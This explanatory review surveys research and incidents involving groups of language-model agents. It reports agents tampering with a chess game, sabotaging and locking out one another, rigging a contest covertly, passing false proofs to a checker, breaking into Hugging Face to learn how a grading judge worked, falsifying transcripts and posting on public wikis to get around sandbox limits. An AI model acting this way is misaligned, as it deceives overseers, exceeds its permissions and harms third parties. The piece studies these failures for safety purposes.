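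The weakness doesn't seem to be inherent in language models. In 2024, Schultz and colleagues at DeepMind trained a language model on board games and used it to guide a search through possible moves. The system reached grandmaster level at chess while considering about as many moves as a human grandmaster does. Lehrach and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn the rules of a game into a program, which an ordinary search algorithm then used to choose moves. Their system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine out of ten games. In both systems, as in Cicero, a search or planning algorithm does work that language models do badly when they choose moves directly.

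An LLM agent with tools may also have options that a game-trained agent lacks. Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) told LLM agents to win against Stockfish, a chess engine stronger than any human, and let them run commands on the computer that hosted the game. Reasoning models such as o1-preview often tried to tamper with the game instead of playing it. AlphaZero could not have done this, because it could only make legal moves. The hide-and-seek agents did exploit flaws in their simulated world, but they needed hundreds of millions of games to find them by trial and error, whereas a language model starts with knowledge of what a file is and how changing one might change the result.

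### Are systems of language models multi-agent systems?

The field of multi-agent systems is much older than language models, and some of its researchers think work on language-model agents has ignored it. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* that many supposed multi-agent systems lack features the older field considered essential.

La Malfa and colleagues first object that developers train language models to answer users, not to interact with other agents. Prompts assign the models roles, and a central program decides who acts when. Some such systems amount to asking several models the same question and taking a vote. This is a fair description of many commercial tools, but not of Diplomacy matches or pricing games, where each agent has its own goal and chooses its own moves. Researchers have also begun to train language models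 against each other, as Piche and colleagues did, though usually after pre-training. La Malfa and colleagues want pre-training to include cooperation and competition.

Another objection concerns timing, which also affects the comparisons above. In the older field, agents act whenever they are ready, so one may receive new information before it has finished processing the old. La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 papers on language models that dealt explicitly with this. Hypothetical Minds took about 45 minutes to play an episode of 1,000 steps, or almost three seconds per step, and the game did not advance until it acted. AlphaStar had to play StarCraft in real time. If the game kept running, an agent that reasons in sentences would lose some or all of its advantage over one that reacts immediately.

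They also criticise environments designed around text because ordinary language is slow, expensive and ambiguous, and they would prefer structured formats for routine messages. They add that language models are unpredictable, so no environment that contains them can be fully deterministic. That is a serious problem for a safety procedure that has to work every time. In a game, however, randomness in a player's choices isn't a defect, and playing poker well requires it.

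La Malfa and colleagues present counterarguments to their own position. Companies have built useful systems with simple central control, and better memory may solve some of the problems with text. Several firms have also introduced standard protocols for communication between agents, which partly meets the critics' demands.

Their last criticism is that, of more than 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour in groups of language models, only a few defined a way to measure it. Most described whatever the researchers found interesting. An observer who sees two agents cooperate can't tell whether either changed the other's mind or both would have made the same moves anyway, though the usual defence of this approach is that biologists also began by watching ants and flocks of birds. Wongkamjan and colleagues could tell whether players had changed each other's minds because they recorded each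 player's plan before negotiation began.

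## Groups of language-model agents with tools: test environments and real incidents

Agents that can edit files, run programs and post messages can go beyond the moves of a designed game by undoing each other's work, locking each other out or asking each other for help. In 2026, researchers gave groups of such agents hours to work in shared environments and recorded what they did. That year, agents that OpenAI was testing formed much larger groups that nobody had planned.

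### Three agents and one program

Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model conflicting instructions. Each copy had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, on a machine that all three could control. At first, none knew that the others existed. The researchers watched each group for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times per model.

Agents of every model soon concluded that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, kept shutting down rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. The researchers sorted the outcomes into four kinds: force, when one agent locked the others out; passivity, when all but one gave up; truce, when all agreed on a way to settle; and no settlement. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended in force or no settlement, while 98% of runs with Mythos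 5 ended in a truce. Agents that reached a truce often apologised for the sabotage, removed it and asked a person to decide.

The conflict resembles the game of chicken, but unlike the drivers in that game, these agents could report the contradiction to the people who gave the instructions.

The 98% figure is based on how the runs ended, and some Mythos 5 agents locked the others out before making peace. In several runs, the agents agreed to hold a contest to see which language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught doing so. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their own instructions. This outcome counts as a truce, although two of the three users might not have agreed to it.

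Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in real use, but it built this scenario to produce conflict, so the results don't show how often such conflicts occur. Copies of one model may also agree on terms more easily than agents from different companies would.

Agents with a common goal also interfered with each other's work. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the code and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few reached the shared version. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided this problem mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

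### Whom to believe

Agents that work together have to rely on reports they can't check. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a listener agent made 10 to 15 choices, for example between two routes it couldn't see. Four scouts reported on overlapping parts of the scene, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. The listener wasn't warned, but it could notice when one scout kept contradicting the others. At higher lying rates, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

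The scouts were simple scripts, so this experiment measures how well a model detects lies and can't show whether models lie to each other. Detecting the scouts' lies is also easier than detecting those of a real deceiver, who might start telling the truth once the listener became suspicious.

In a second test, which rewarded trust, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while facts that only individual agents knew showed that the other was better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents reached a correct majority in about 85% of 400 runs, but groups of other models did so in only 17% to 36%. Most models did no better than four voters tossing coins, who would reach a correct majority 31% of the time,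 since a two–two tie doesn't count.

An agent that became more suspicious of everyone would do better with the scouts and worse in the discussion. To do well in both, it has to judge which source to trust on which point. Mythos 5 did best in both tests, so a model can improve at both. Reputations and courts help people decide whom to trust, but Anthropic notes that agents mostly lack them.

### Copies that choose alike

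Copies of a model often make the same choice at the same time. In an early version of the fantasy-game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked another group to build something impressive, more than half the agents chose one of two kinds of project. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have talked to each other. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on one strategy and then all defected at once, which sharply reduced their total rewards.

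Za and colleagues found that models cooperate more with a player whose choices they expect to match their own. That similarity helps only while the common choice is to cooperate. If each of ten agents has a 10% chance of defecting in any round and they decide independently, at least half of them defect together about once in 600 rounds. If they always choose alike, all ten defect together about once in ten rounds. Both cases average one defection per round, but ten simultaneous defections may cause a system to fail even if it can withstand one or two.

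Agents that make similar choices can also overload a shared resource. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no way to coordinate, each agent began sending up to 30 requests per second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Each agent had a reason to ask more often, as in any social dilemma, and none had a different idea of how to behave.

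Anthropic offers these cases as examples and doesn't report how often most of them occurred. It expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and come from different companies.

### False proofs in a shared library

Copies of one model behaved differently from one another in an experiment that Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in September 2026. According to the technology site tbreak, 100 agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same weights, but each had a different mathematical persona. They had to prove 71 conjectures in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The agents had a public bulletin board and private messages, and a shared library stored every proof that the checking program accepted. They were told in their instructions that the program would detect any attempt to bypass it and that such attempts would earn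 no credit.

In the first 57 minutes, the group honestly solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw that let false proofs pass. Others came across its accepted files in the library and copied the method, and within 27 minutes the remaining 34 problems were also marked as solved. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* gives the resulting split:

| Group | Agents | Behaviour |
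|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Cheated despite the ban |
| Converts | 5 | Refused at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused and objected |
| Unaware | 62 | Kept working on real proofs |

The converts gave two main reasons. They saw false proofs enter the library without penalty and concluded that the threat of zero credit was a bluff. Each problem also closed to everyone once the program accepted a proof, so an honest agent could lose all its work to a rival that cheated. As with apples that never grow back, an agent that held back just left more for the others.

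Even so, 24 of the 38 agents that noticed the cheating objected to it. Some warned other agents or stopped work, while others asked the organisers to cancel the false results. Clark (2026) explains in *Import AI 472* that they failed because they could not challenge a proof, remove it from the library or punish the agent that had submitted it. Their complaints went to a channel that nobody was monitoring. By contrast, the agents that Vinitsky and colleagues trained to punish free-riders could do so by zapping them.

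Paglieri and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked institutions rather than norms, and recommend graduated penalties and ways to settle disputes. That is a reasonable reading of what the objectors wrote, but none of the accounts describes a run in which agents could penalise each other or settle disputes. The agents in Anthropic's conflict used control over a shared machine mostly to attack each other, so if agents had been able to remove proofs, cheats might also have used that power to get rid of honest competitors.

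The Next Web also argues that cutting off communication wouldn't have prevented the cheating and would only have made it harder to expose. The first claim is doubtful, because the method spread through the library. Without the library, each agent would have had to find the flaw itself or learn of it from a message. The percentages come from a single run, although the same split between cheats, converts and objectors reportedly appeared in others.

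### A message board that nobody planned

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could attack vulnerable software. Each agent was meant to work alone on a task from a benchmark called ExploitGym. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked on the investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

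Many of the benchmark's tasks were impossible, which its designers hadn't intended. On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of them left a request for help where other agents could find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

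The agents organised themselves as they worked. One agent with a large remaining budget began handing out work and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received tasks that could be traced to it. Agents named owners for shared files and could call for a hold or a veto. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes, and the second version spread. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents adopted digital signatures to prove who they were.

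These arrangements didn't always work. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. Other agents ignored requests to pause and blocked each other's work.

The agents could use the board almost immediately, and they often understood very compressed messages from strangers the first time they saw them. Self-play partners in Hanabi, by contrast, had to build up their private conventions over many games. METR suggests that the agents could understand strangers' messages because the senders and readers were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

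### Why the agents took part

The agents had already found a way to produce the answers they needed to pass their tests. But they expected an automated judge to read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way, so they attacked Hugging Face, hoping to find files that showed how this judge worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include such a check, so the attack did not improve their scores (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

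Helping each other made sense given what the agents believed. One agent could pass without making it harder for another, whereas in the DeepMind experiment one agent's success closed a problem to the rest. A general way to fool the judge would have helped every agent stuck on an impossible task. Impossible or very hard tasks seem to have driven the activity. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

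Some agents went further and ran experiments that could ruin their own chances but would give the others information. Some looked for agents with little budget left and pressured them to volunteer. The agents they pressured were often failing anyway, so they may have had little to lose. One agent prepared a risky experiment but cancelled it after estimating that it had more to lose than the group had to gain.

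METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it as unethical and outside their task. They did so because they thought it would help the board's research and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". In one case OpenAI describes, an agent wrote that it shouldn't harm real systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. Other agents refused to take part or rejected particular tactics, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

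METR counted 533 agents as active on the board when the attack began, and more than 90% of them soon joined in. That rate doesn't describe the models' behaviour in general, because, as Anderson observes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an agent would probably find the board only if it was already looking for ways to cheat. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched never used the board.

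OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began with its own training. It trains some agents to delegate work to others, and thinks they carried the habit over to tasks they were supposed to do alone. Using its monitoring tools, OpenAI also found that agents shared data with each other more often as one training run went on. That run contributed to the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the incident. The increase fits OpenAI's explanation but doesn't prove it, since other things also changed during the run. The Decoder reports that METR would like investigators to be able to remove parts of the training data and measure the effect. Researchers routinely run this kind of test on small game-trained agents.

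### How solid the account is

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. The investigators couldn't run the main model themselves. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents involved. METR noticed that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that Sol had misled the investigators. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

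The number of messages is the most reliable part of the account because it comes from stored records of the board. The agents' motives are less certain because they are inferred from the agents' own written reasoning.

OpenAI had also switched off or left out many of the safeguards it uses for customers. When it later repeated the tests with the software and instructions of its public products, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. OpenAI was testing its own models and has an interest in this result. Even so, the earlier tests do not show that the same models behave this way in ordinary use.

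### Thousands of posts on a German wiki

A second group of agents had started communicating even earlier, on a public wiki for German-speaking programmers. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes a report by Von Arx, Slade Byrd, Kitts and Larsen, who had discovered their posts. The agents said they were OpenAI's. According to Clark, their task involved looking things up on the web, and they were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. They used the wiki to ask for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions.

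tbreak reports that the agents first managed to post on 24 May, and that activity rose sharply in June, when they began to address one another. The researchers counted about 18,000 posts. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) adds that the posts came from 3,700 different names. Since the agents chose these names themselves, one agent could have used several. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident, and told Reuters that it wasn't related to the attack on Hugging Face.

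The researchers had the agents' public posts but not their private reasoning, so this case provides less evidence about their motives. But the researchers didn't need the developer's cooperation. They found the posts in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by agents, and OpenAI hadn't announced the incident. Within days, outsiders had reported 12 more affected websites, according to Fortune (2026), and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding others. There are therefore probably more incidents than those published.

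Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, expects agents to create such channels more often as they become more capable. The recent discoveries are weak evidence for this, because people had only just begun to look for these channels. But more than one company's models have shown the behaviour. Anderson reports that the UK's AI Security Institute saw copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinate across separate test runs through public code repositories.

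### Simulated companies and open-ended trials

Several projects have let agents run for days or weeks without a fixed game. In 2025, the podcast *Shell Game* followed a group of agents that were meant to start and run a technology company. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* reports that the project often went wrong. Early in 2026, millions of agents joined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they posted odd philosophy and tried to manipulate each other. But people were often directing them, so a strange post isn't good evidence of what agents do on their own.

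The AI Village has grown from four agents to 27, which work eight hours a day on goals such as opening online shops. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* compares it to a field site rather than a controlled experiment. For *Agents of Chaos*, 20 researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts and persistent memory, sometimes trying to make them fail. The paper describes 11 cases, including agents that obeyed people who weren't their owners. Reports like these can reveal problems that nobody had thought to test for, but they can't show how common those problems are, because the writers chose which events to describe.

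### Whether good conduct adds up

Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that a group of agents can lack safety properties that each of its members has. The simplest reason is that a group needs only one member to make a harmful discovery. If each of 100 agents independently has a 1% chance of finding a flaw in a test, the chance that at least one finds it is 63%. If the agents share a library, all of them can use the discovery. A developer who tested agents one at a time would see honest work in about 99 runs out of 100.

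A second reason is that agents influence each other. During the attack on Hugging Face, some agents justified their actions by saying their peers were doing the same. Anderson warns that the strength of this effect is unclear, because these agents were already cheating and may have welcomed an excuse. He also wrote that there was no evidence of any agent trying to stop the others, but OpenAI's later account contradicts this by describing agents that objected. He cites a more direct comparison by Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. Huang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, likewise argue that some group failures can't be reduced to failures of individual agents.

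Groups can also be more capable than their members, although the evidence is mixed. METR thinks the agents on the message board achieved things that no single agent could have. In a more controlled test, Anthropic compared 45 agents searching for security flaws together with agents that each searched an assigned part of the code alone. The group found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21, but the group produced about four times as much text, and about half of its flaws were in places the separate agents hadn't been told to search. In the parts of the code that both searched, the two methods found about as many flaws for the same amount of text. They had only 12 flaws in common, so communication seems to have changed what the agents looked for more than how efficiently they found it.

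Anderson also predicts that rogue groups will tend to have ambitious goals, because an agent that can't reach its goal alone has more reason to recruit others. The agents in the July incident looked for help when they got stuck, but they never moved on to anything more ambitious than passing their tests. Anderson accepts that the incident gives his prediction only mixed support.

Training agents to resist one another could cause different problems. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation where agents run competing vending-machine businesses, Claude models lied, threatened rivals and formed cartels. Anderson reports that Anthropic traced this to training on business tasks and to training meant to protect the models from hostile agents. When Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.
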